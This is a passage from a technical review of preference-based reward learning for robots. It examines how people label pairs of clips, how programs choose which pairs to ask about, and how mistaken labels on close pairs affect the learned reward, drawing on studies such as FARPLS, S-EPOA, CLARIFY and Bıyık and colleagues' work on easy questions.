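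d(x, y) = log [p(y | y) / p(y | x)]

where p(y | x) is the probability that a robot starting in x will be in y, averaged over future steps with later steps counting for less. Suppose this probability is 0.2 for a robot that starts in y and 0.1 for one that starts in x. The distance is log 2, or 0.7. If the robot hardly ever gets from x to y, and the probability is 0.002, the distance is log 100, or 4.6. A neural network estimates these distances by learning to distinguish pairs of states from the same run from pairs that come from different runs. It keeps learning during training, because a better policy may reach the handle sooner.

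A clip contains many states, so the method uses only the first and last of each:

distance between clips = ¼ [d(start₁, start₂) + d(end₁, end₂) + d(start₁, end₂) + d(end₁, start₂)]

The average distance is small if all four states are close together, as they are when both clips show the arm gripping the handle. The method chooses pairs by combining this distance with disagreement sampling. It scales distance and disagreement to between 0 and 1 and, with the paper's main settings, gives each pair the score (2 − distance) × (0.1 + disagreement). A large distance can at most halve the score, while high disagreement can multiply it by up to eleven, so a pair from two different stages can still score highest.

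States that are close by this measure may not look alike. Luan and colleagues describe a four-legged robot early in training, when the moments before and after a fall are a short distance apart. Clips of these two moments would look very different, and anyone could say which was better.

The researchers also checked whether people see the same stages as their method does. They mixed pairs chosen by their method with pairs chosen by PEBBLE, an earlier method that used disagreement sampling here, and hid which method had chosen each pair. The researchers again did the labelling themselves. They gave 50 judgements per task on pairs of two-second clips, saying only whether both clips showed the same stage. They said yes more often for the new method's pairs, so the distance matches people's idea of a stage to some extent. But they didn't judge which clip was better, so the check doesn't show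 that people find same-stage pairs easier to rank or label them more accurately.

The training results can't show this either, because the labels came from a simulated teacher that compared exact returns. With 2,000 labels, a robot trained by the new method opened a door in 78% of attempts, against 29% for PEBBLE. With 10,000 labels, the figures were almost 100% and 93%. Because the labels were exact, the new method's advantage must have come from more informative pairs. The method also beat PEBBLE on walking and running tasks, which have no obvious stages, so some of the gain may have little to do with stage misalignment.

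### Eleven ways for two successes to differ

People can have trouble weighing differences even when both clips show the whole task. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, studied videos of a simulated robot arm moving one of six cans from a table to a bin on another table. The videos lasted up to about eight seconds. The robot succeeded in every video used in the main study, so labellers had to choose by how it did the task.

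The researchers first interviewed 12 people, most of whom knew little about robotics. Each had compared 36 pairs, taking about 26 seconds per pair on average, and then talked through a recording of the session. Most ranked their criteria, and everyone put either safety or efficiency first.

Participants found it hard to settle on a ranking because they didn't yet know what the robot could do. One thought it essential that the robot not knock the can over, because it probably couldn't grab a fallen can. He changed his priorities after seeing it pick one up. Others couldn't tell whether a path was long because they didn't know how long paths usually were. People also missed details, such as a slight collision between the can and the table. Some lost concentration, and one called the work "incredibly tedious".

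Lyu and colleagues used the interviews and earlier research to list 11 features. In the main study, they asked the 21 people who used an ordinary interface which of these features they had noticed.

| Criterion | Feature | People who overlooked it, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collisions | 0 |
| Safety | Distance from the table and its edges | 2 |
| Safety | Contact force | 14 |
| Efficiency | Speed | 7 |
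| Efficiency | Path length | 6 |
| Efficiency | Time | 6 |
| Efficiency | Power use | 18 |
| Task quality | Smoothness of speed | 7 |
| Task quality | Smoothness of path | 2 |
| Task quality | Angle between gripper and can | 8 |
| Task quality | Grasp position | 7 |

Many people overlooked force and power, which is unsurprising because neither is visible in a video. About a third of the group also overlooked speed, which is plainly visible. These figures come from what people reported after the session, and someone who said they noticed collisions may still have missed a particular one.

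The new interface adds buttons that replay key moments, such as each collision, the pick-up, the release and the can's highest point. Charts show how unusual a trajectory is on its most extreme feature. The program starts with clearly different trajectories, so labellers see the range of behaviour before judging fine differences. It occasionally repeats an earlier pair, then shows a message of praise if the labeller gives the same answer and suggests a break if not.

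### Giving the same answer twice

In the main study, 21 people used this interface and another 21 used the ordinary one, which had two videos side by side and a progress bar. Everyone labelled 105 different pairs, drawn from 30 trajectories, and saw 10 of those pairs again. Consistency was the share of the 10 repeated pairs on which a person gave the same answer both times.

| Measure | Ordinary interface | FARPLS | p-value |
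|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 79% | 89% | 0.005 |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds | 0.002 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 | 0.20 |
| Mental load (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 | 0.44 |

People who used the new interface were more consistent but took 39% longer, about 16 seconds per pair instead of 12. Confidence and mental load did not differ significantly, though with 21 people in each group the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

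The improvement in consistency may come from praise or the selection of pairs rather than from the replays and charts. Only the FARPLS group was praised for repeating an answer, which could have encouraged people to stick to their earlier choices. The groups also labelled different selections from the 435 possible pairs. The ordinary interface showed random pairs, while FARPLS began with clearly different trajectories, so its early repeats may have been easier. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the effects of the parts of their ordering method.

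Consistency limits how accurate labels can be. Suppose a labeller must choose one of two clips, forgets the earlier answer, and picks clip 1 with probability p each time. The chance of giving the same answer twice is

p² + (1 − p)²

If a labeller has an 88% chance of choosing clip 1 each time they see a pair, and their answers are independent, they will give the same answer twice 79% of the time. They will be right 88% of the time if clip 1 is better and 12% of the time if it is worse. Under these assumptions, a labeller who is 79% consistent cannot be right on more than 88% of pairs, whatever the correct answers are. At 89% consistency, the limit is 94%. Consistency does not set a useful lower limit on accuracy. A labeller who always prefers the faster arm can be perfectly consistent but wrong on most pairs if the reward depends on care.

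The same averages could also come from a mixture of firm answers and guesses. If people always repeated their answer on some pairs and guessed at random on the rest, they would have been guessing on 42% of pairs with the ordinary interface and 22% with FARPLS. That would be a substantial improvement, but it still would not show that the firm answers were correct.

Labellers who answer a repeated pair differently aren't always making a mistake. The man who changed his priorities after seeing the robot recover a fallen can might well change his answer to an earlier pair, and his new answer would be better informed. But people who recognise a repeated pair may copy their old answer, even if it was wrong.

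The study had no ground-truth reward to compare the labels with, and Lyu and colleagues had too few participants and labels to train a reward model. Their results therefore show that people repeated their own labels more reliably with the new interface, but not whether those labels were closer to a correct order or would train a better robot.

### Noticing one difference, weighing several

The difficulty of comparing clips depends on how their differences are spread over features. *S-EPOA* attributes labelling errors to clips that look alike, but likeness can also make a choice easier. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) presents a model of choice in which the ease of a comparison increases with the ratio

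overall difference in value / sum of the differences on each feature

Each feature is weighted by how much it matters, and the denominator adds the absolute values of the weighted differences. If one robot trajectory leads another by 5 points on safety but trails by 4 on efficiency, it leads by 1 overall and the ratio is 1/9. If two trajectories are equally efficient and one leads by 1 on safety, the ratio is 1, its maximum, because there is nothing to trade off. The Bradley–Terry model predicts 73% correct answers for both pairs because the overall gap is 1 in each.

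The ratio is also 1 if the lead on safety is only 0.01, perhaps because the gripper clears a table edge by one more millimetre. Someone who knew about the millimetre and cared about safety could choose easily, but a labeller first has to see it in a video, and the model does not include that difficulty.

Clips with similar rewards can be hard to rank for two reasons. They may differ in one small feature, which the labeller has to notice before the choice becomes simple. They may also differ in several features that favour different clips, so a labeller who sees every difference may still struggle to decide whether a shorter path makes up for a rougher grasp. Many pairs involve both problems, as when a labeller compares two paths carefully but misses a slight collision.

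Labellers are probably more aware of a hard trade-off than of a detail they have missed. Someone who can't decide between speed and safety can skip the pair or call a tie, but someone who misses a collision may choose the faster arm without any doubt. In the main FARPLS study, one group used an ordinary interface and the other used a system that displayed features such as force and power. When asked whether they might be overlooking important details, both groups gave almost the same rating, about 4 out of 7, although most people with the ordinary interface had not considered force or power at all. Lyu and colleagues suspect overconfidence. The ratings are too imprecise to settle that, but they suggest that a low skip rate is poor evidence that labellers have noticed what matters.

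### Which help suits which pair

Like slower playback, replays of key moments suit pairs where the labeller might miss something, and they don't require anyone to decide how much each feature matters. The charts in FARPLS are less suited to close pairs because they show the feature on which a trajectory is furthest from the collection's average. If both arms take an unusually long path, the chart shows path length, even if the two paths are equally long and the difference is in the grasp. A chart of the feature on which the two trajectories differ most would be more useful.

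Extra information can also change which features people judge by. One participant said he would turn to less important features, such as power use, when he could not tell the trajectories apart by collisions and smoothness. This is most likely to happen with close pairs. If the true reward ignores power use, displaying it could make labels more consistent but less accurate.

Choosing clips from the same stage of the task leaves labellers with fewer differences to weigh, because they no longer have to compare a good approach with a good pull. Clear instructions can also help if they specify how much of one quality is worth giving up for another. The ranked lists in *CLARIFY* don't do this, so they could mislead even a careful labeller. Showing people a wide range of behaviour first, as FARPLS does, gives them a better idea of what counts as a long path or a rough grasp.

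A program could also weigh several features for the labeller by combining them into one score. In the trade-off model, this makes the comparison easier whenever it cancels out opposing differences. But someone then has to supply the weights, which the labels were meant to reveal. Displaying each clip's return, as Cao and colleagues did, is the extreme case of this.

Matching clips by stage may make the differences between them harder to see. Two clips of an arm gripping the same handle involve less of a trade-off than a reach and a pull, but they may differ only in the angle of the gripper. Labellers then have to notice that angle to choose between the clips, so they may need replays and close-ups most for same-stage pairs.

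## Choosing which pairs to ask about

In most of these experiments, a program selects which clips people compare. It may have thousands of candidate pairs and a limit of a few hundred questions, so it looks for the pairs whose answers will improve the reward model most. Several popular selection rules tend to pick pairs that people find hard to judge.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a household robot that fetches plates. The robot has to learn how fast its owner wants it to move, and it starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. The owner couldn't tell 4.9 metres per second from 5.1, even though asking them to choose between the two looks ideal because either answer would rule out half of the speeds.

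An easier question would divide the speeds at the same point. Suppose the reward for a speed is minus its distance from the owner's ideal, and the ideal is 3. The speeds 4.9 and 5.1 are 1.9 and 2.1 away from it, so the return gap is 0.2, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts a correct answer 55% of the time. This question is hard whatever the owner's ideal is. The speeds 2 and 8 also have their midpoint at 5, but they are 1 and 5 away from the ideal, so the gap is 4 and the predicted accuracy is 98%. This question is still hard if the owner's ideal is very near 5.

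### The information in one label

There is nevertheless a sound mathematical reason for asking about close pairs. Let d be the return gap and p = 1 / [1 + exp(−d)] the Bradley–Terry probability that the labeller chooses clip 1. Let y be 1 if they choose clip 1 and 0 if they choose clip 2. The log-probability of the answer is

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

As d increases, p rises at the rate p(1 − p), so the slope of this expression with respect to d simplifies to y − p. The slope shows how strongly one answer pushes the estimated gap up or down. At the true gap, its mean is zero and its variance, called the Fisher information, is p(1 − p). With n independent labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1 / √[n p(1 − p)].

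| Return gap | Information per label, p(1 − p) | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 38 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 89 |

A label is most informative when the two clips have equal reward. When the gap in reward is wide, nearly everyone chooses the better clip, so it takes many labels to distinguish a gap of 3 from a gap of 4.

This is consistent with the earlier calculation that a close pair may need a thousand labels, because that calculation was about finding the better clip, not measuring the gap. With a hundred labels, the standard error is about 0.2 for a gap near zero and about 0.47 for a gap of 3. If the gap is 0.1, the error is twice the gap, so we still don't know which clip is better. A gap of 3 is more than six standard errors from zero, so the better clip is clear.

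The result also depends on the Bradley–Terry curve. For any other curve, the information in a label is

(slope of p)² / [p(1 − p)]

Suppose a labeller guesses whenever the gap is below 1. Then p stays at one half throughout that range, its slope is zero, and so is the information. The pairs that are worth most if accuracy declines gradually are worth nothing if people have a threshold. (If the labeller may call a tie, the tie at least shows that the gap is small.)

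Allowing for careless answers has the opposite effect and strengthens the case for choosing close pairs. If people answer 10% of pairs at random, the information falls by about a fifth at a tie, from 0.25 to 0.20, but by more than half at a gap of 3, from 0.045 to 0.020.

*DAPPER* (2025) presents a method for generating pairs that people can tell apart, and provides some evidence on how people fail. The researchers set a target feature for the behaviour and counted the policy closer to it as the right answer. People called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable, and none once the difference exceeded 0.4 on the paper's scale. When they chose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity. Out of 100 of the most similar pairs, people would therefore leave about 60 undecided and get at least 32 right and at most 8 wrong, while guessing on the same 40 would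 give about 20 right and 20 wrong. The test sorted pairs by difference in features instead of return, but it suggests that answers to close pairs can be informative if people are free to decline the pairs they can't tell apart.

### Pairs on which reward models disagree

Disagreement sampling is a common way to look for informative pairs. Researchers train several reward models on the same labels, and each model predicts how likely a person is to choose the first clip in a pair. Labellers then compare the pairs for which these predictions vary most.

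Suppose three models predict return gaps of −1, 0 and 1 for a pair. The probabilities they give that the labeller prefers clip 1 are 27%, 50% and 73%, with a variance of 0.036. For another pair they predict gaps of 2, 3 and 4, which are just as far apart. The probabilities are 88%, 95% and 98%, and the variance is 0.0018, about twenty times smaller. The logistic curve flattens at wide gaps, so the same spread in predicted gaps produces a much smaller spread in probabilities.

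Mu and colleagues made this into a formal proposition in *S-EPOA*. They assume that the models' estimates of each clip's return scatter around the true return in a normal distribution with standard deviation c, and that the errors for the two clips are independent. The estimated gaps then scatter around the true gap Δ. The variance of the resulting probabilities has no exact formula, so the proof replaces the logistic curve with a normal one of nearly the same shape, which gives

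disagreement ≈ μ(1 − μ)(1 − 1/t)

where μ = 1 / [1 + exp(−Δ/t)] and t = √(1 + πc²/4). Because c is the same for every clip, the last factor is constant and only μ(1 − μ) varies between pairs. It falls from 0.25 at a tie to 0.105 when the scaled gap, Δ/t, is 2. If c is 2, that corresponds to a true gap of about 4.1, and disagreement falls from 0.127 to 0.053.

The approximation can understate how strongly the rule favours close pairs. When c is very small, disagreement is proportional to the square of p(1 − p), so at a gap of 2 it is about 18% of its value at a tie, whereas the approximation gives 42%.

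The assumption of equal uncertainty about every clip is a more serious weakness. Reward models are usually less reliable on unfamiliar behaviour, so they may disagree most about a pair with one very odd clip, even if the returns are far apart. The errors also aren't independent when two clips look alike, because a model that overrates one will overrate the other. If c is 2 and the errors have a correlation of 0.95, disagreement on a tied pair is 0.018, well below the 0.053 for two unrelated clips with a gap of about 4. For two identical clips it is zero. The proposition therefore gives a reason to expect the rule to select clips with similar returns, but not clips that look alike. Mu and colleagues conclude that it selects both.

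Later experiments in *CLARIFY* support the part about returns. Mu and colleagues used a simulated teacher that skips a pair if the return gap is less than half of an average clip's return. On four tasks, the teacher could answer only 13% to 32% of the pairs chosen by OPRL, which uses disagreement sampling. It could answer 32% to 50% of the pairs chosen by two other methods, for which the paper doesn't mention disagreement sampling.

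*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), which trained simulated robots on human labels, also notes that pairs chosen by disagreement "often look identical to humans". The researchers added a skip option and included more randomly chosen pairs. The pairs may look identical because the reward models in such experiments typically receive joint angles and velocities as numbers, so they can disagree sharply over a detail that barely shows on a screen. The selection rule doesn't check whether a person could see that detail.

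### The robot's uncertainty and the person's

Bıyık and colleagues were criticising a different rule, called volume removal, which aims to rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible with each answer. For a pair of clips, its score is

1 − (s₁² + s₂²)

where s₁ and s₂ are the probabilities of the two answers, averaged over all the reward functions that are still possible. The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 whenever the two answers are equally likely. A clip paired with itself therefore gets a perfect score, though the answer teaches the robot nothing. Bıyık and colleagues argue that the method has worked in practice only because the computer's search tends to stop before it finds such a pair.

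Their alternative separates two reasons for an even prediction. The robot may not know what the person wants, or the person may have no clear preference. The score they propose is the information gain,

H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the reward function)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is how uncertain the person would be, averaged over the reward functions they might have.

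Suppose the robot has narrowed the possibilities to two equally likely reward functions, A and B:

| Gap under A | Gap under B | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

The best pairs to ask about are those where the clips differ widely in reward but the robot doesn't yet know which is better. The robot learns as little from an obvious pair, such as a clean run and a fall, as from a clip paired with itself, because both candidate reward functions predict the same answer.

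Fisher information favours ties because it measures how well a label can detect a small change in the reward gap between two clips. Information gain also covers large uncertainties, such as whether the owner likes fast or slow movement. There are many of these early in learning, so the most informative questions can also be easy. Once only small uncertainties remain, the most informative questions will tend to compare clips with closer rewards. This fits the simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, in which information gain reduced wrong answers, especially to early questions.

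The simulated users gave an average of 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers per run under information gain, depending on the task, and 5.1 to 6.0 under volume removal. When they could answer "about equal", the averages fell to 1.1 to 1.7 under information gain and 2.0 to 2.8 under volume removal. The users had a soft threshold for giving that answer. With the paper's setting, they called 46% of exact ties equal, 38% of pairs with a reward gap of 1 and 10% of pairs with a reward gap of 3.

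Bıyık and colleagues also tested the method on people. Fifteen worked with a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 worked with a real robot arm that reached past obstacles. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, and this difference was statistically significant on the two simulated tasks.

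At the end of the study, the researchers showed participants the behaviour learned under each rule on the two simulated tasks, and participants preferred the behaviour learned with information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers had no ground-truth reward for these participants, so they measured ease and satisfaction but not how often the answers were correct. Unlike in most work on this question, the participants were outsiders who compared the rules blind.

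The method can also assign each question a penalty and stop asking when no question is useful enough to outweigh its penalty. One of the penalties in the paper is lower for pairs that differ mostly in one feature, which would spare people difficult trade-offs. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) repeats the case for easy questions in a system that also learns from demonstrations.

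Information gain still relies on a model of how people choose, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. If the model wrongly predicts that people can see a certain gap, the method will select pairs with that gap. Their robots also had simple rewards, each a weighted sum of a few features, so a computer could keep track of the possible weights. That is much harder when the reward is a neural network with many thousands of parameters.

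### Clips from different skills

S-EPOA tries to get distinguishable pairs by producing more varied behaviour in the first place. It has four steps:

1. The agent practises for 500,000 to a million steps without any task reward. A list of ten numbers, called a skill, goes into its policy, and the agent earns more for reaching states that are typical of the current skill but rare overall. Different skills therefore come to produce different behaviour.
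2. A neural network learns to predict the return of each skill according to the current reward model.
3. The program samples pairs of clips from different skills. It scores each pair by (1 + difference in predicted return) × (1 + disagreement), with both quantities scaled to between 0 and 1, and asks about the highest-scoring pairs.
4. The agent continues with the best skill out of 50 sampled ones, and training on the reward model improves it further.

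A pair scores 2 if it has the greatest disagreement but no difference between the skills, or the greatest difference but no disagreement. A pair halfway up both scales scores 2.25, so the rule favours pairs with some of each.

Mu and colleagues counted how many of the chosen pairs their simulated teacher could distinguish:

| Task | Disagreement sampling | S-EPOA |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running | 33% | 48% |
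| Walker running | 24% | 46% |
| Quadruped walking | 36% | 38% |
| Quadruped running | 25% | 29% |

The gains are large on two tasks and small on the other two, and the test favours S-EPOA because the method selects for nearly the same thing the teacher measures. S-EPOA picks skills whose predicted trajectory returns differ, and this teacher compares whole trajectories. Two skills with very different returns over a whole episode could still look much the same in a clip of a second and a half.

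The researchers also labelled pairs themselves, 20 in each of three runs per method, and their labels matched the ground truth more often for S-EPOA's pairs than for those of three other methods. S-EPOA's agents also learned faster and reached a higher return with a simulated teacher that never made mistakes, so fewer labelling errors can't fully explain why they learn better. On the running quadruped, the practice phase brought a large improvement even when the program then chose pairs by disagreement.

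### Learning from skipped pairs

S-EPOA needs an agent that can practise in its environment. CLARIFY instead works with a fixed set of recorded behaviour, and uses the pairs labellers skip to predict which other pairs they would skip.

The method starts with a batch of random pairs, which people answer or skip. A neural network then learns to turn each clip into a list of 16 numbers, called an embedding, which serves as the clip's position in a space. One part of the training moves the clips of a skipped pair closer together and those of an answered pair further apart. On its own, this part might put all the clips from skipped pairs at a single point, since it doesn't use which clip people preferred.

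Another part of the training takes two answered pairs at a time. It moves the two winners closer together and the two losers closer together, and pushes each winner away from the other pair's loser. Any two answered pairs can be combined, so 100 answers provide 4,950 combinations. In the resulting space, clips with high returns gather in one region and clips with low returns in another, with a gradual transition between them.

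The program first filters candidate pairs based on how often people answered earlier pairs at each embedding distance. Suppose candidate pairs fall equally often at short, medium and long distances, and people answered 40%, 60% and 80% of these. The pairs selected by the paper's formula would be about 5% short-distance, 25% medium and 70% long. People should then answer about 73% of the selected pairs, compared with 60% of random ones. From the selected pairs, the program takes those with the greatest disagreement.

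Mu and colleagues compared CLARIFY with OPRL on a walking task, with themselves as labellers. Each method had three runs of 100 labels.

| Measure | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs answered | 63% | 53% |
| Accuracy on answered pairs | 87% | 67% |
| Episode return of the trained walker | 421 | 266 |

At those rates, 100 pairs would produce about 55 correct and 8 wrong labels under CLARIFY, and 36 correct and 18 wrong under OPRL. CLARIFY's higher accuracy could come from selecting pairs with wider return gaps, and doesn't mean that people became better at judging close pairs.

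The difference in episode return is more important. Both methods used the same type of reward model and trained the walker in the same way, so the choice of pairs is the most likely cause. The difference of 155 is large compared with the standard deviations of 52 and 34, but three runs is a small sample. The paper also doesn't report whether the labellers knew which method had chosen a pair. Both walkers scored well below the 830 that the same training achieved with the ground-truth reward.

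### Why the clearest pairs are not the best

Mu and colleagues found that a robot did worse when they selected pairs only for clarity. They took pairs only from the embedding distances with the highest share of clear answers, and used a simulated teacher that skipped close pairs but never gave a wrong answer. On a dial-turning task, the robot succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 78% under the full method. On a task of sweeping an object into a target area, it succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 68%.

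Disagreement sampling did better than that on the sweeping task, with a success rate of 61%, even though the teacher could answer only about a quarter of the pairs the method chose. Fewer answers about well-chosen pairs evidently helped more than a full set of obvious answers.

The researchers attribute this to the clearest pairs being too similar to one another. The embedding sorts clips largely by return, so many of these pairs presumably compare a success with a clear failure. After a few such answers, the reward model can predict the rest, but it has learned little that would help a robot that already reaches the object choose between two ways of pushing it. Metcalf and colleagues' walkers likewise learned less about standing and walking from the pairs people agreed on most than from random pairs.

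Information gain gives a rough way to compare easy and hard pairs. Suppose the reward model is 95% sure which of two clips is better, and the labeller never errs on such an easy pair. The answer provides 0.29 bits of information on average. For a harder pair, the model considers either clip equally likely to be better, and the labeller is right 85% of the time. That answer provides 0.39 bits, despite the errors. If the labeller's accuracy on the harder pair falls to 75%, the answer provides only 0.19 bits. The two answers are equally informative when accuracy on the harder pair is about 80%.

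The best pairs to ask about depend on the labeller as well as the model. A careful expert can give useful answers on harder pairs than someone who spends four seconds on each. A program could use catch trials and repeated pairs to estimate how hard a pair can be before a labeller's answers become too unreliable to be useful, but it would have to keep updating the estimate, since both the model's confidence and the agent's behaviour change during training.

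### Asking which pair is easier

A program can also leave part of the selection to the labeller. *Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "distinguishability query", which shows the labeller two pairs of clips at once. The labeller first says which pair is easier to tell apart, then chooses the better clip in that pair only.

Suppose the labeller finds clips A and B easier to tell apart than C and D, and prefers A to B. The program can infer that A has the higher return and that the gap between A and B is wider than the gap between C and D. The labeller has then provided some information about C and D without having to guess which is better.

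An ordinary choice between two clips gives only their order, but the size of the gap in reward can also matter. In Knox and colleagues' gamble, the order of the outcomes is the same whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the agent should gamble only if it is 11. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the size of a gap can be estimated from how often people choose the worse clip, but wide gaps take many labels to estimate.

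Feng and colleagues report faster learning on standard benchmarks, particularly in simple control tasks where the strength of a preference matters. The evidence that people find the queries easier is weaker. The abstract of *Comparing Comparisons* says the format "is expected to reduce the cognitive load", and the lay summary states that the questions are easier for people to answer, but neither describes a user study.

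Such a study would need to measure time as well as accuracy, because the labeller has to watch four clips to give one preference. Deciding which pair is easier can also be hard. If the reward gaps in the two pairs are 3 and 0.2, the choice should be simple, but if they are 3 and 2.9, people may have to guess, even though they could judge each pair correctly on its own.

People may also call a pair easy to tell apart because the clips look different. A robot arm reaching for a window handle looks different from one pulling it, but the two clips may have similar returns. If labellers judge by appearance, the program will infer a wide gap in return where there may be a narrow one. It would be safer to ask in which pair one clip is more clearly better, and a user study could compare the two wordings.

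## What wrong labels on close pairs do to the learned reward

However a program chooses its pairs, some will be close, and people will mislabel some of those. There are good reasons both to expect these mistakes to do little damage and to worry about them. Nearly all the experiments use simulated teachers, so their results depend partly on how each teacher makes its mistakes.

### Why a mistake may cost little

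If a labeller ranks a clip with a reward of 10 above one with a reward of 10.1, and the agent learns the worse behaviour as a result, the agent loses 0.1 per clip. If the labeller ranks a fall above a stride, the agent could lose nearly all its reward.

A wrong answer also distorts the fitted reward less when the pair is close. Suppose 100 people label one pair, and the reward model fits only their answers. Changing one answer from right to wrong shifts the fitted gap by roughly 1 / [100 p(1 − p)], where p is the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing the better clip. The shift is 0.04 for a tied pair and about 0.2 for a gap of 3. A shift of 0.04 is still enough to reverse the order of two clips whose rewards differ by less than 0.04.

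Labels on other pairs can restore the correct order of close clips when the labeller guesses, just as they did when the labeller tied clips less than 1 apart. If clips A, B and C have returns of 0, 0.8 and 1.6, the same labeller, now forced to choose, always prefers C to A but picks C over B only half the time over many choices. This implies that B is better than A. An even split of answers has the same effect on the loss as a set of ties, so with equal numbers of answers on each pair, the fitted model again puts neighbours 0.76 apart.

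This works because the labeller guesses on the close pairs. If every answer on those pairs were wrong, the labels would form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. The fitted model would then give all three clips the same reward, even though the labeller can easily tell A from C. If three quarters of the answers on the close pairs were wrong, the model would still get the order right, but the rewards of neighbouring clips would be only 0.34 apart.

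The inference about A and B also needs a third clip that labellers can distinguish from one of them but not from the other, so its return must lie between 1 and 1.8 or between −1 and −0.2. If returns are spread evenly over a range of 10, with A and B near the middle, 16% of clips qualify. If B is only 0.05 better than A, 1% qualify.

A reward model can do more than this by using what different clips have in common. How much it gains depends on what it has already learned about the environment. In experiments by Metcalf and colleagues (2023), PEBBLE reached a normalised return of 0.21 on a walking task with 50 perfect labels. When the reward model also learned how movements follow one another, the return rose to 0.66. The same version failed to learn two robot-arm tasks, so we can't assume that pooling information across clips will work.

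### How small mistakes add up

A reward gap that is hard to see in a clip can matter over a whole episode. If one gait earns 0.02 more per step than another, it leads by 1 point over a 50-step clip and by 20 points over a 1,000-step episode. One point was the smallest gap in Mu and colleagues' walking test for *CLARIFY*, and 20 points is 2% of that walker's maximum episode reward. One confusion of this size is tolerable, but an agent changes its behaviour many times during training, so repeated confusions could add up.

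Suppose the agent makes ten changes in a row, each of which raises or lowers its return by 0.1 points per clip, and labellers compare the old and new behaviour only in close pairs. If they guess, the gains and losses partly cancel, and the return typically ends up about 0.3 points per clip from where it started. If they choose the worse behaviour every time, the agent loses 1 point per clip, or 20 per episode, although no label was wrong by more than 0.1. Comparing the newest behaviour with the oldest could reveal the loss, but not if labellers all liked something that had increased along the way, such as an upright posture.

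The problem may get worse late in training, when most pairs could be close. If labellers guess on 70% of pairs, 35% of the labels are wrong, and there are few clear pairs left from which to infer the right order. This might be why Metcalf and colleagues' crowd-trained walkers fell behind after the last round of labels, although other explanations also fit.

### How simulated teachers get labels wrong

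Researchers have represented unreliable labelling in very different ways:

| Simulated teacher | Pairs affected | Label given | Wrong labels among these pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Pref, ties | Clip returns closer than a threshold | Tie | None |
| B-Pref, mistakes | A random 10% of all pairs | Reversed | All |
| B-Pref, stochastic | All pairs | Chosen with the Bradley–Terry probability | 50% at a tie, 27% at a gap of 1, 5% at a gap of 3 |
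| S-EPOA | Trajectory returns closer than 10% to 30% of the recent average | Random choice | Half |
| CLARIFY | Clip returns closer than 50% or 70% of an average clip's return | Skipped | None |
| Similarity noise | The most similar clips, 10% to 40% of all pairs | Reversed | All |
| Uncertainty noise | The closest predicted returns, 10% to 40% of all pairs | Reversed | All |

Li and colleagues introduced the last two in their 2026 study. B-Pref also has a short-sighted teacher, which gives each step's reward 0.9 times the weight of the next. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight. This teacher's mistakes should fall mostly on close pairs, because when two clips' total rewards are far apart, the reweighting usually won't change which clip scores higher.

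The S-EPOA teacher is most like a person who guesses on close pairs, except that it measures closeness over whole trajectories. Mu and colleagues justify this by arguing that people judge a policy by its overall effectiveness, but a labeller sees only the clips. If one clip shows a stride and the other a fall, and their full trajectories have about the same total reward, this teacher chooses at random, while a person would choose the stride.

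The labeller in *S-EPOA* also makes many more mistakes than the 10% in B-Pref. At the 30% setting, it guessed on 64% to 76% of the pairs chosen by disagreement sampling. About half of such guesses are wrong, so 32% to 38% of all its labels must have been wrong. The "error rate" in *S-EPOA* is the width of the threshold, so a rate of 0.3 is not comparable with 30% wrong labels in other papers.

### Ties and skips instead of guesses

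Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and another learning method, with ten runs per condition. They found that labelling close pairs as ties helped more than always naming the better clip on hard tasks, such as teaching a four-legged robot to walk. Both methods often did poorly with the mistaken and stochastic teachers.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison with five runs per condition. With PEBBLE, ties raised the average return from 620 to 743 on the four-legged robot and from 877 to 931 on the walker, and the success rate from 37% to 53% on a nail-hammering task. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and ties lowered the success rate of another method, Meta-Reward-Net, from 67% to 44% on the hammering task. The benefit of ties is therefore plausible but depends on the method.

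If labellers skip close pairs, the reward model has no wrong labels to learn from, but it also gets no information about those pairs. In *CLARIFY*, Mu and colleagues raised the largest skipped gap from 50% to 70% of an average clip's return. Their method's success rate hardly changed on the dial-turning task (78% and 79%) and fell from 68% to 60% on the sweeping task. With OPRL, which chooses pairs by disagreement, success at opening a drawer fell from 73% to 47%. Most of the other changes were small, so a robot can often learn these tasks without any labels on close pairs.

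### Filtering out surprising labels

Labellers don't always mark a tie or skip a pair when they should, so researchers have looked for ways to find wrong labels afterwards. Neural networks usually learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so the filter in RIME treats a label as suspect if it strongly contradicts the patterns learned so far.

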